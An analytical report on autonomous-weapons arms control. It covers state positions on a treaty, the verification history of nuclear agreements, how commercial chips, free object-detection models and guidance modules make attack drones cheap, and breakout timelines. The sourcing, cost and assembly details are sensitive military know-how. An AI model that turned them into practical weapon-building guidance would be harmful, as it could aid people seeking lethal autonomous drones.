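The best-known official claim that verification is the obstacle comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created. In March 2021 it judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was then technically unverifiable. It opposed a global ban, partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. It also thought future binding limits would probably need effective verification, and urged the government to develop the technical means.

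American diplomats have since argued on other grounds. In September 2026 they asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. They also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they meet their legal obligations, which they called a "confidence building and transparency measure". Jurist reports that in November they preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

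Officials may still believe what the commission wrote. But if they do, it's odd that they haven't asked the expert group to study verification or included it in their list of topics on which the group needed more time.

### Who supports a treaty, and on what terms

The number of supporters depends heavily on what one counts. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* cites an analysis by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which found that 47 of 58 submissions in 2024 backed some form of prohibition or regulation. The article also names China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom among the countries that were opposed or undecided.

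Votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee look more lopsided. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2025 result as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Support rose slightly to 163 votes in October 2026. But a government can vote for "an instrument" and still want a voluntary one. During the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states that favoured a binding treaty or were open to negotiations. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's broader figure of 130 countries in favour, with about a dozen opposed. The CCW has only 128 parties, so that figure must include countries outside it.

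Supporters hardly mention verification either. In a November 2025 working paper, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) declared on behalf of 42 parties that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The paper includes no call for inspections or any other international checks. In September 2026 Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Ireland regretted that the final report no longer included traceability, which would help investigators later, but none of them proposed investigations by foreigners.

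So dozens of governments are willing to negotiate despite weak verifiability. Many of them have little to lose, because they have no autonomous weapons and no rival likely to use them. Pakistan has more to lose. It has a large army and a hostile neighbour, India, that prefers further discussion to negotiations, yet it still joined the 42. But the consensus rule means that this support carries little risk. Pakistan could be fairly sure that Russia or the United States would block a treaty long before Pakistan had to decide whether to trust India to keep one.

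### Three explanations

Governments might stay out because they fear others will cheat, because they want to keep a useful weapon, or because they dislike the treaty for some other reason and use verification as a pretext.

Verification can be a pretext only if governments publicly cite it. Gleason's account of the anti-satellite talks fits this explanation well, because the Reagan administration cited verification in public while protecting its missile defence plans. Today's opponents of a treaty on military AI mostly cite existing law instead, so that is more likely to be their pretext, if they have one.

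Existing law may not be their whole objection. If the law already covers these weapons, a treaty that restates it should do little harm. Yet Løvold reports that Russia objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in November, and that the head of its delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Türkiye would accept the word "must" only if it was understood to add nothing to a state's existing duties. Both positions are legally defensible, since a carelessly drafted restatement can create new obligations. But both governments also have a large stake in drone warfare or the drone business.

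The public record supports the second explanation best. Russia, China and Israel all refer to defence or military necessity, and the states that resist binding rules include several of the most advanced producers of these weapons. The vote on a related resolution, which Mexico proposed in 2025 on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, also supports this explanation. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the eight opponents have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

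Fear of cheating is a poor explanation for that vote, because the resolution was not binding and no rival could have gained an advantage by agreeing to it and then cheating. France's vote is especially hard to explain this way, since France is open to negotiating on autonomous weapons. But France was not necessarily defending a plan to let software launch missiles. It had already pledged in 2022, with the United Kingdom and the United States, to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The three countries may have disliked others setting rules for their arsenals.

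A government's silence about verification is not strong evidence that verification doesn't concern it. The CCW belongs to the law of war, and diplomats there are used to discussing what weapons do to people rather than how to count them. Governments also have a tactical reason to avoid the subject, because one that calls a treaty unverifiable may be told to accept inspectors. Türkiye's refusal to share source code or training data suggests that several governments would refuse. Fear of being inspected could therefore keep a state out as effectively as fear that others will cheat.

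Singapore came closest to expressing concern about what other countries would do. It called a binding treaty the "gold standard", but warned that one would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. Even perfect inspection of the treaty's members wouldn't remove this concern, because it is about countries that never join.

### Why states sign treaties that nobody verifies

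Unverified treaties are common, which suggests that governments don't insist on verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, and sorted them into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. At the two middle levels, states report on themselves and nobody checks, or members can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements, or about 50, were at the lowest level, which has no oversight. That was more than at any other level.

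Governments reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Wan and colleagues produced this analysis at a two-day research event, and some of the categories look rough. They list the SALT agreements among those that built up independent inspection, though the two sides relied on their own satellites for monitoring. Their explanation for the decline is also hard to follow. They first say that verification requires mutual trust, then that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The second explanation makes more sense, since states that trust each other need inspectors less.

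The drop to zero in the 2000s may not mean that states stopped caring about verification. The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia set new warhead limits without inspections of its own, but inspections under the 1991 START treaty were still running.

Verification could still be important even though 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight, because the database contains only agreements that states reached and leaves out talks that failed over inspections. Suppose governments discuss 200 possible treaties. For 100 of them, cheating would be obvious or pointless, and 50 of these succeed without any oversight. For the other 100, cheating would be dangerous and hard to see, so none can succeed without verification, but 75 succeed with it. Of the resulting 125 treaties, 40 percent have no oversight, even though half of the proposals needed verification to succeed.

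States may also sign an unverified treaty because they never wanted the weapon, or because they can watch each other without the treaty's help. The second reason explains why the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. The states that matter most to an autonomous weapons treaty want the weapons and can't easily see each other's software, so for them the record of unverified treaties is not very encouraging.

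### Three inspections or seven

Verification shaped the nuclear test ban of 1963, even though the treaty has no verification provisions. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air are easy to detect from a distance, but seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets feared the inspectors would spy. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

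No seismologist had calculated either number. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have about a 20 percent chance of visiting at least one test site with three visits, and about a 42 percent chance with seven. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and so do better, though they might reach the right place and find nothing. Science can improve these estimates but can't determine whether 20 percent is enough, because that depends on how much five secret tests would help the Soviets and how much they would lose if the Americans caught them.

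The two governments never closed the gap between three and seven inspections, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. It had no inspections because it covered only tests that each side could detect for itself. Verification was a large part of the reason that the ban left out underground tests, although in a database of treaties it would look like evidence that governments don't mind weak verification.

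The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that what counts as adequate verification is a political decision. Technical evidence limits the range of plausible answers, because instruments have detection limits and evasion takes resources. Politicians choose how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to get the result they already wanted.

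One such uncertainty was whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but whether anyone could exploit it depended on the geology, the construction work, the chance of containing the blast, and the other traces a cheat would leave. The science didn't settle the argument over a full ban. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy and treated any remaining possibility of it as disqualifying, while supporters emphasised how hard cheating would be and the consequences of being caught.

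An argument about autonomous weapons would probably go the same way. An opponent of a treaty can always describe a violation that no inspector would find, such as a few engineers training a small targeting network in an ordinary office. A supporter can answer that an army would need to test the network and install it on thousands of drones before it mattered, and that someone might reveal the work. Both would be right, so the commission's phrase "technically unverifiable" rests on an unstated political judgement about how many undetected drones would be too many.

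Under Gallagher's argument, whether a treaty is adequate still depends partly on technical evidence, not just on how much negotiators want it. Seismology improved, and scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. As instruments got better, opponents could point to fewer plausible ways to evade a ban. No comparable international effort exists for autonomous weapons, so there is little evidence to counter governments that object to a treaty on verification grounds.

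### Public opinion

Surveys provide much more evidence on whether people support a treaty in principle than on whether they would still support it if rivals cheated. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. Earlier Ipsos polling found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries. Løvold doesn't say that respondents in either poll were asked what they would want if other countries broke the rules.

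In two survey experiments that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. That suggests the 94 percent figure would fall if people had the same fear. But Horowitz didn't test a treaty, so his experiments don't measure how much of the lost support good inspections would restore. A better experiment would describe the same treaty to everyone and vary only the chance of catching a violator. Running it on the officials who advise governments would be even more useful, since they decide whether a risk of cheating is acceptable.

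### What would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be an offer to accept a particular rule if inspectors could check it. A government that stays out only because it fears cheating should be able to make such an offer. The American demand for seven inspections was one. No opponent of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons made one in the 2024 submissions or the September 2026 debate. China came closest to naming its terms, but its condition was a definition rather than verification.

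An offer of inspections can be insincere, as the American proposal for missile inspections "anytime, anywhere" showed. It is more believable if the government has worked out what foreign inspectors would see at its own bases and is still willing to let them in. Paying for research on verification, as the American commission recommended, is also a good sign, because a government that really regards verification as the obstacle has an obvious interest in doing so.

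Another test is whether a government objects less to rules that are easier to check. If it fears cheating, it should be less hostile to a cap on large armed drones, which satellites can count, than to a ban on software, which satellites can't see. If it mainly wants to keep its weapons, it should resist the cap just as hard, or harder if it owns many large drones. The government's private records would help most, but historians usually wait decades to see them.

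Supporters of a treaty could test this much sooner, when the experts meet in March 2027. One supporter could propose the sealed recordings that Gubrud and Altmann designed, and ask each opponent whether it would accept a rule on human control if compliance were checked that way. An army would hand over only hashes until somebody opened an inquiry, so a government would find it harder to cite secrecy than if it had to share source code. If it still refused and suggested no other method, fear of cheating would seem a poor explanation for its position.

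## How commercial AI products support domestic military industries

If Singapore is right that a treaty has to include the capable states, the number of states it needs increasingly depends on what engineers can buy on the open market. An attack drone that flies the last stretch to its target by itself costs Ukrainian units about $450, and many of its parts come from companies that mainly serve hobbyists and makers of robots and consumer electronics. A government that starts from such parts skips much, but not all, of the work that used to go into a guided weapon.

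### From the shelf to the weapon

The body accounts for little of a drone's price. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells one of its models at every stage of assembly. At the prices given in Mukhina's *About $150 for airframe, about $875 for finished glider* (2026), more than 80 percent of the money goes on what is inside. Almost any country has workshops that could make the body. In Ukraine, established makers of plastic and aluminium goods added drone frames to their product lines, according to *Building the Arsenal*, the Snake Island Institute's study of the industry's suppliers.

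Ordinary daylight cameras are cheap and come from the hobby market, but armies also fight at night, and thermal cameras need special sensors and lenses. By one estimate in the same study, about 90 percent of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine are Chinese. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* lists a Ukrainian guided drone with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias (roughly $1,100), about two and a half times the price of a comparable daylight model.

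A drone that recognises objects needs a small onboard computer. Nvidia sells such computers for robots and smart cameras under the name Jetson, and in 2024 it launched a developer kit in the current Orin generation at $249. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Orin module on a Chinese circuit board inside the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar counts from captured Russian drones, American companies made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of the total. Russia obtained these American processors despite heavy sanctions and while at war with a country that the United States was arming, and a government under no sanctions can simply order them.

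Object-detection software can be free. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a neural network that anyone can download. Such networks come trained to recognize cars and people in everyday photographs, but anyone who wants to use one in a weapon has to supply pictures of a particular enemy's vehicles as they look from above, under netting, through a cheap thermal camera. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), Ukrainian developers did this early on by training publicly available models further on classified footage from the war.

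An army can also buy the computer and the software together. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone modules that fit many kinds of drone. Each is a compact chip with the software already installed, and some include a camera. The Ukrainian module TFL-1 costs between $50 and $100, according to RBC-Ukraine.

Cloud companies rent out the computing power to train such software. A data-centre chip costs a few dollars an hour, so the 1,000 chip-hours assumed earlier for a small recognition model would cost a few thousand dollars. Russia is good evidence that a state needs very little computing power for this kind of weapon. Bondar reports that its national strategy aims to expand computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. A single large American data centre already has several times the target capacity. An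 army that uses cloud services depends on the company's willingness to provide them and its ability to keep them running. Ukraine relies on Starlink's satellites for long-distance communications, and the Snake Island Institute notes that interruptions have at times materially undermined operations.

Few commercial products help with the steps after that. A state has to gather its own military data, make the parts work together, test the result against an enemy trying to defeat it, and then build it in quantity. Russia's Kronshtadt Group sells a product for part of the first task, Mushtra-E, which retrains a drone's recognition software on new footage and sends the updated version back to the aircraft. It is designed to accept only footage from the customer's own drones. This protects the customer's secrets, but a customer that has never used its drones in war will have little useful footage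 for retraining.

### Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of how far a country can get with commercial products, because it is one of the poorest in Europe and had very little drone industry before 2022. The Snake Island Institute estimates that seven companies made drones there in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. In 2022 those seven companies built perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 drones, while the country imported about 530,000, nearly all of them Chinese. By early 2025, according to a deputy defence minister, Ukraine was making up to 200,000 drones a month of the first-person view (FPV) type alone, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera.

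Growth has continued since. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. (The headline is wrong twice. The ministry was counting deliveries, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 percent.)

Most of these drones have little or no AI, and the guidance modules keep them on course when the radio link fails. An FPV pilot usually loses the link near the target, where jamming is strongest and the drone is flying low. With the TFL-1, the pilot marks a target from up to a kilometre away, and the software then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it without the radio. The module's maker, a Kyiv company called The Fourth Law, was founded in 2023. Pilots were flying with the TFL-1 by March 2025,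 and assembly lines now produce tens of thousands of drones fitted with the company's modules every month, according to DroneXL (2026).

The drone maker Vyriy priced its version at 18,500 hryvnias, Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) reports, which was about $448 at the time. The Fourth Law says that its module adds about 10 percent to the cost of a drone and makes strikes two to four times as effective. The first figure looks low. DroneXL gives the module's price as about $70, and without it a $448 drone would cost $378, so the increase is nearer 19 percent. It hardly matters. What an army cares about is the cost of each hit, which is

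price of a drone ÷ share of drones that hit.

If one in five unguided drones hits its target, each hit costs $1,890. If the module doubles the hit rate, each hit costs $1,120, and if it quadruples the rate, $560. The saving is between 41 and 70 percent, regardless of the initial hit rate.

No independent test of the claim is public. According to Breaking Defense's summary of an earlier study by Bondar, drones with AI guidance often need one or two attempts per target, while others need eight or nine. That would be at least a fourfold improvement, and the manufacturer claims at most about that much. The two figures may measure different things. But even a small improvement would justify the cost of a $70 module, and Ukraine's allies evidently believe such modules help. Germany is paying for 50,000 Shrike drones with a rival module from the Swiss-American company Auterion, according to Rozouvan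 (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*. Deliveries began in July 2026.

The draft rules on autonomous weapons would probably not cover any of these drones, because a person picks the specific target. But The Fourth Law's roadmap starts with guidance over the last stretch of flight and ends with drones that search for targets and destroy them on their own.

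How Ukrainian the drones are depends on the part. The table combines the Snake Island Institute's survey of 30 manufacturers with estimates from Militarnyi.

| Part | Made in Ukraine | Still imported |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | More than 85 percent of the surveyed firms make them or buy them locally | Carbon fibre, for the most part |
| Communications and control | 50–70 percent | Advanced radio chips, complex circuit boards |
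| Flight electronics and motors | Up to 25 percent | Chips, circuit boards, magnets |
| Thermal cameras | Up to 25 percent | Sensors and lenses |
| Batteries | Local firms assemble the packs | The cells |
| Satellite navigation | Local firms assemble some modules | Receiver chips, motion sensors |

Electronics labeled "made in Ukraine" are often foreign chips that a Ukrainian company soldered to a foreign board. Twenty-nine of the 30 surveyed firms import from China. One chip, which overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video, comes only from China, and no Western company makes a cheap equivalent. Non-Chinese alternatives exist for other parts, but they cost more. A Chinese power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents, while an American or German one costs $1 to $1.50.

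Customs records suggest that Ukraine is becoming less dependent on Chinese drone parts. The share of imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90 percent at the start of 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (2026). The real fall is probably much smaller, since many parts that arrive from Poland or the Czech Republic very likely came from China originally. Oleksandr Yakovenko, head of the large drone maker TAF, says that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. Ukraine could bear the higher cost, since a $448 drone would still cost only about $720, but it might not be able to withstand losing more than half its output during a war.

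Ukrainian firms also have to outbid Russian buyers. Yakovenko once tried to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month, but Russian buyers bought the factory itself before he could close the deal.

### Türkiye

Türkiye built its drone industry earlier and more slowly. Baykar, the family firm that makes the Bayraktar TB2, began in 1984 as a maker of car parts. The United States wouldn't sell the Turkish government the armed drones it wanted. The TB2 first fired a guided munition in a 2015 test. A ground crew controls the aircraft and chooses its targets, so the TB2 is evidence about the use of commercial parts, not about autonomy.

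Early TB2s used an Austrian engine designed for light aircraft and a Canadian camera to find targets. In 2022 Lithuanians raised money to buy one for Ukraine for about €5 million, but Baykar then donated the aircraft. An American Reaper, which flies higher and carries far more, costs roughly six times as much. Baykar has since sold the TB2 to more than 30 countries and reported $1.8 billion of exports in 2024.

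The TB2 drone's foreign parts became a problem in 2020, after Azerbaijan used TB2s against Armenian forces. Canada stopped exporting the camera, and the engine's maker stopped supplying Baykar. Aselsan, Türkiye's large military electronics company, produced a replacement camera, and Turkish firms developed their own engines. A newcomer could not have produced the camera, but Aselsan had relied on military orders since the 1970s, so Türkiye already had engineers who knew how to build a targeting camera when the commercial supply stopped.

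The TB2 also shows how quickly a good product can become outdated. According to the Snake Island Institute, Ukraine had about a dozen at the end of 2021, with 24 more planned. They destroyed a number of Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, but largely disappeared from the front once Russian air defences were organised. Ukraine can now buy around 12,000 guided FPV drones for the price of one TB2.

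### China

China's armed forces draw on software from the open market. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They based it on Llama 2, a language model whose weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) Meta had put online under a licence that forbade military use. They trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. In their paper, they claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how this was measured.

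A downloadable model is useful because its developer has already done the large-scale training. Meta had done that work, so the researchers only had to add the 100,000 records. Joelle Pineau, then a research executive at Meta, dismissed those records as a drop in the ocean, because most such models learn from trillions of words and word fragments.

Downloading this version of Llama 2 saves the cost of training it. According to Meta's documentation, training took about 369,000 chip-hours, or $370,000 to $740,000 at one to two dollars an hour. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also gives its models away, reported that the final training run of its much larger V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier failed experiments. The Chinese army could obviously still afford such sums, so the download mainly saves it time and the work of scarce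 researchers. A poor country might not be able to get such a model any other way.

In October 2025 Reuters counted about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that used one. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That is about five milliseconds per scenario, too short for a large language model to reason about each one, so presumably the model set up the problem and an ordinary simulation did the rest.

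Tenders and research papers show that Chinese military institutions want these models and can adapt them, but they are weak evidence of what an army uses. They don't establish that any Chinese headquarters trusts a model during operations, or that the model gives good advice in them.

Russia also relies on commercial AI models, and it has less choice about doing so. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia's defence and security services must rely only on domestically developed AI, but Bondar finds that Russian developers build applications for government and military use on Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek.

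### What became cheaper and what didn't

The Javelin is a reasonable comparison from the traditional arms industry because it too locks on to a target before launch and then flies there by itself. The US Army has paid between about $80,000 and $200,000 per missile, depending on the year and what the price includes. The Ukrainian drone costs 180 to 450 times less. The two aren't quite equivalent, since the Javelin has a bigger warhead designed to destroy a tank with one hit, while a drone carrying one to four kilograms may need several attempts. But even nine drones cost about $4,000, a twentieth of the price of the cheapest Javelin.

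Development has also become faster. The Javelin took seven years to go from its main development contract in 1989 to service in 1996. The Fourth Law took about two years from its founding to produce a module that pilots used in combat. It could work that quickly because it was adding one function to an existing drone, using a camera and a processor that others had already developed.

Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, write that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which need heavy infrastructure, while private companies lead in AI, where advances can come from small laboratories. This contrast fits software well, but drones still depend on heavy infrastructure, which has moved to another country. It includes chip plants, refineries for the rare metals in magnets, and facilities that grow crystals for thermal lenses. China produces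 more than 80 percent of the world's germanium, which those lenses need. According to the Snake Island Institute, even a plant for advanced radio circuit boards or optical fibre would take years and at least $10 million to build, and a modern chip factory costs billions.

Western attempts to mass-produce small drones also rely heavily on Chinese rare-earth materials, according to RUSI (2025), a British defence institute. The Fourth Law merged with its sister company, the thermal camera maker Odd Systems, in December 2026 and wants to fund its own sensor factories in Europe and the United States, according to Stanislavova (2026), in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*.

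Commercial products have hardly made larger weapons easier to build. Türkiye makes some of the world's most successful drones, yet the prototype of its new fighter, the KAAN, first flew in 2024 on American engines. No consumer product contains an engine that manufacturers could adapt for a fighter.

### From a working drone to a force

A guidance module such as the TFL-1 does less than its advertising suggests. It steers the drone only for the last kilometre, and a pilot still has to fly it to that point over a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. Satellite navigation often fails near the front as well. The makers quote a range of more than 40 kilometres for one new model, but they gave another outlet a figure of 15 to 30, depending on the weight of the warhead. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes a drone with similar guidance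 that reportedly hit a target 110 kilometres away, but one successful flight is little evidence of how often such drones reach their targets. Ukrainian firms also avoid jamming without AI by controlling drones through up to 30 kilometres of optical fibre, which unrolls behind the drone.

Analysts disagree about whether commercial parts are good enough for a drone that picks its own targets. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that drones with machine vision couldn't yet tell targets apart by themselves and still relied on people. Bondar concludes that the V2U probably can select targets. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the summer of 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication. This doesn't prove that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio might just be flying to coordinates entered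 before launch, as cruise missiles do. But Bondar also relies on evidence from the onboard computer and the drones' behavior. In one reported incident in May 2025, seven of them left their planned route when they came across a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar's account is more convincing because it is later and draws on recovered hardware, although much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, who have reasons to make Russian drones sound frightening.

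If Bondar is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon made largely from commercial electronics. By Bondar's account it identifies targets by contrast, shape and motion, which would make it poor at telling a military lorry from a bus. The same is true of a second Russian type, the Molniya, which began as a garage project. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Molniya with an Nvidia Jetson Orin chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A weapon can now select a target using inexpensive hardware, but selecting a lawful one takes much better data and far more testing, which a government can skip if it doesn't care whether its targets are lawful.

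Good training data for military AI are scarce because they mostly come from wars. Ukraine has four years of footage and has begun to share it, and Powers mentions an agreement that gives Britain access to battlefield data for developing AI drone swarms. A country at peace, with no partner at war, would have to train its software on data from exercises and whatever it can find online.

Companies may also announce or demonstrate systems that never enter military use. Kronshtadt, the company behind Mushtra-E, announced in 2021 that its planned Grom aircraft would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones, which would divide tasks among themselves and replace losses. Two years later it hired another firm to write the swarm software. In 2024 it showed a new airframe but no evidence that the system worked. Ukrainian soldiers whom Bondar's team asked had never encountered it, and by August 2025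 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya was a less ambitious design, but it was cheap, and the Russian state paid to mass-produce it once it had proved effective.

Large numbers of drones also require people to fly and repair them. Russia began the war without a system for training drone operators, and volunteers filled the gap. One network, Project Archangel, opened training centres in about 20 cities and has taught thousands of people in courses of two to three months. The defence ministry copied the idea in 2024 and created a separate branch of the armed forces for drones the following year. Commercial suppliers had little involvement in these efforts, and Bondar considers training the decisive step in turning new equipment into combat power.

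### Who can build what

Almost any government that can import parts could now assemble remotely controlled attack drones, probably several thousand of them. Guidance for the last stretch of flight is only slightly harder to obtain. An army can buy the module if a supplier will sell it, or have a small team of engineers adapt free software. In daylight, these drones can hit vehicles that a person has picked out, and they are cheap enough that misses are tolerable.

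Many of the same states could field crude drones that find their own targets, like those Russia appears to be using. Reliable ones are harder to build. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian record contains good evidence of a cheap drone that can tell a soldier from a civilian under fire, and a company that had one would surely advertise it.

Producing hundreds of thousands of drones a month is much rarer. Ukraine did it while poor, but with help that most poor countries could not expect. The European Union paid out €1.2 billion for drones and missiles in one week of October 2026, and Ukrainian makers learned from combat within days whether a design worked. A country of similar wealth with no war and no donors could have the designs and workshops and still take many months to build a stockpile. It would also need its foreign suppliers to keep shipping throughout.

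## What widespread supply does to a treaty

Latency is a state's ability to produce a weapon it does not yet have. Commercial AI products raise it for any country with engineers and a drone workshop, so a government can comply fully with a treaty and still be days away from breaking it. The danger depends largely on the breakout time, which is how long the state would need to produce the weapon once it decided to.

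### How quickly a member could rearm

The best-known breakout estimates concern Iran. Before its first nuclear deal in 2013, Iran needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The fuller agreement of 2015 lengthened this to a year by limiting the capacity of the enrichment plants and the amount and quality of the uranium fed into them, which are the factors that determine the pace according to the Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

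Even these estimates vary. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that analysts disagree about how fast Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges, how many would break and how much uranium it would waste.

Comparable estimates for autonomous drones are hard to find, but the inputs for a rough one are public. Suppose the prohibited capability is a force of 100,000 small attack drones that choose their own targets, and a state already has that many remotely controlled ones, with suitable processors and tested software. If installing the software takes ten minutes per drone, 200 technicians working eight hours a day would finish in about ten days. If each drone also needs a guidance module, and factories make 30,000 modules a month, the job takes a little over three months. A state with almost no drone industry would need much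 longer. Ukraine, which started from almost nothing in 2022, took between one and three years to pass 100,000, in wartime and with foreign money.

| Starting point | What the state still has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Iran before the 2013 deal | Enrich uranium for one bomb | 2–3 months |
| Iran under the 2015 agreement | The same | About 1 year |
| 100,000 remotely controlled drones, suitable processors, tested software | Install the software | About 10 days |
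| The same drones without suitable processors | Fit modules as well | A little over 3 months |
| Almost no drone industry | Build the industry, the drones and the software | Probably 1–3 years |

The nuclear estimates stop before anybody has built a bomb, while the drone estimates end with usable weapons. The ten-day figure also assumes that the state has already written software that works in combat. Writing that software is the hardest part, and the state could do it quietly without violating the treaty.

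How visible the work is probably matters more than how long it takes. The Congressional Research Service writes that inspectors would almost certainly notice if Iran tried to break out at its known nuclear plants, so Iran would probably use secret ones. Two hundred technicians with laptops could work on a declared base without anyone outside noticing.

A cap on the number of small drones wouldn't much delay a country that decided to exceed it. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, from over 160 companies, and TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* gives a later figure of 10 million for drones of all types. Just Security reports that actual FPV output in 2025 was about 3 million. A country with that industry and a capped stock of 100,000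 could double it in under five days at full capacity, or about twelve at the 2025 rate, if it had the imported parts.

Latency also helps the victim of cheating. Suppose two rivals can each convert their drones in ten days, and one starts secretly. If the other finds out on day five and starts converting at once, it finishes on day fifteen, five days after the cheat. The head start equals the time detection took. In Nitze's terms, R has shrunk along with A. A treaty between two such states could survive imperfect monitoring unless 100,000 drones could win the war in five days. A victim with no drone industry would be years behind, so widespread supply is much less of a problem between equals than between a drone producer and a neighbour that only imports.

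Gan finds that a pause in frontier AI is harder to maintain when the competitors are similar. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leader in Gan's model doesn't respond faster when the follower does, but an army might if its rival has the same drones and software tools.

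### How many states have to join

Much of Cold War arms control needed only two governments to agree. Lamberth and Scharre argue that the more widely a weapon spreads, the more countries a treaty needs. Altmann's count of around 40 countries with armed drones gives some idea of the scale. If each member has a 95 percent chance of complying for ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is

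0.95ⁿ,

which is 90 percent for two members and 13 percent for forty.

The weak assumption here is that each state's compliance is independent of the others'. States that watch each other may comply together or break the rules together, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that agreements are harder to maintain when one party's defection gives others a reason to defect. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

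A treaty can work without every capable state. Small attack drones have short ranges, so Armenia has far more reason to worry about Azerbaijan's than Brazil's. A regional agreement could hold with a handful of members if those were the states that feared each other. Global rules need many more members, and several of the states that others would most want to include now resist binding rules.

### Outsiders and armed groups

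Treaty members once had some power over states that stayed out, because they could refuse to sell those states finished weapons. That refusal has less effect when a state outside the treaty can order cameras, motors and small computers and assemble the weapons on its own.

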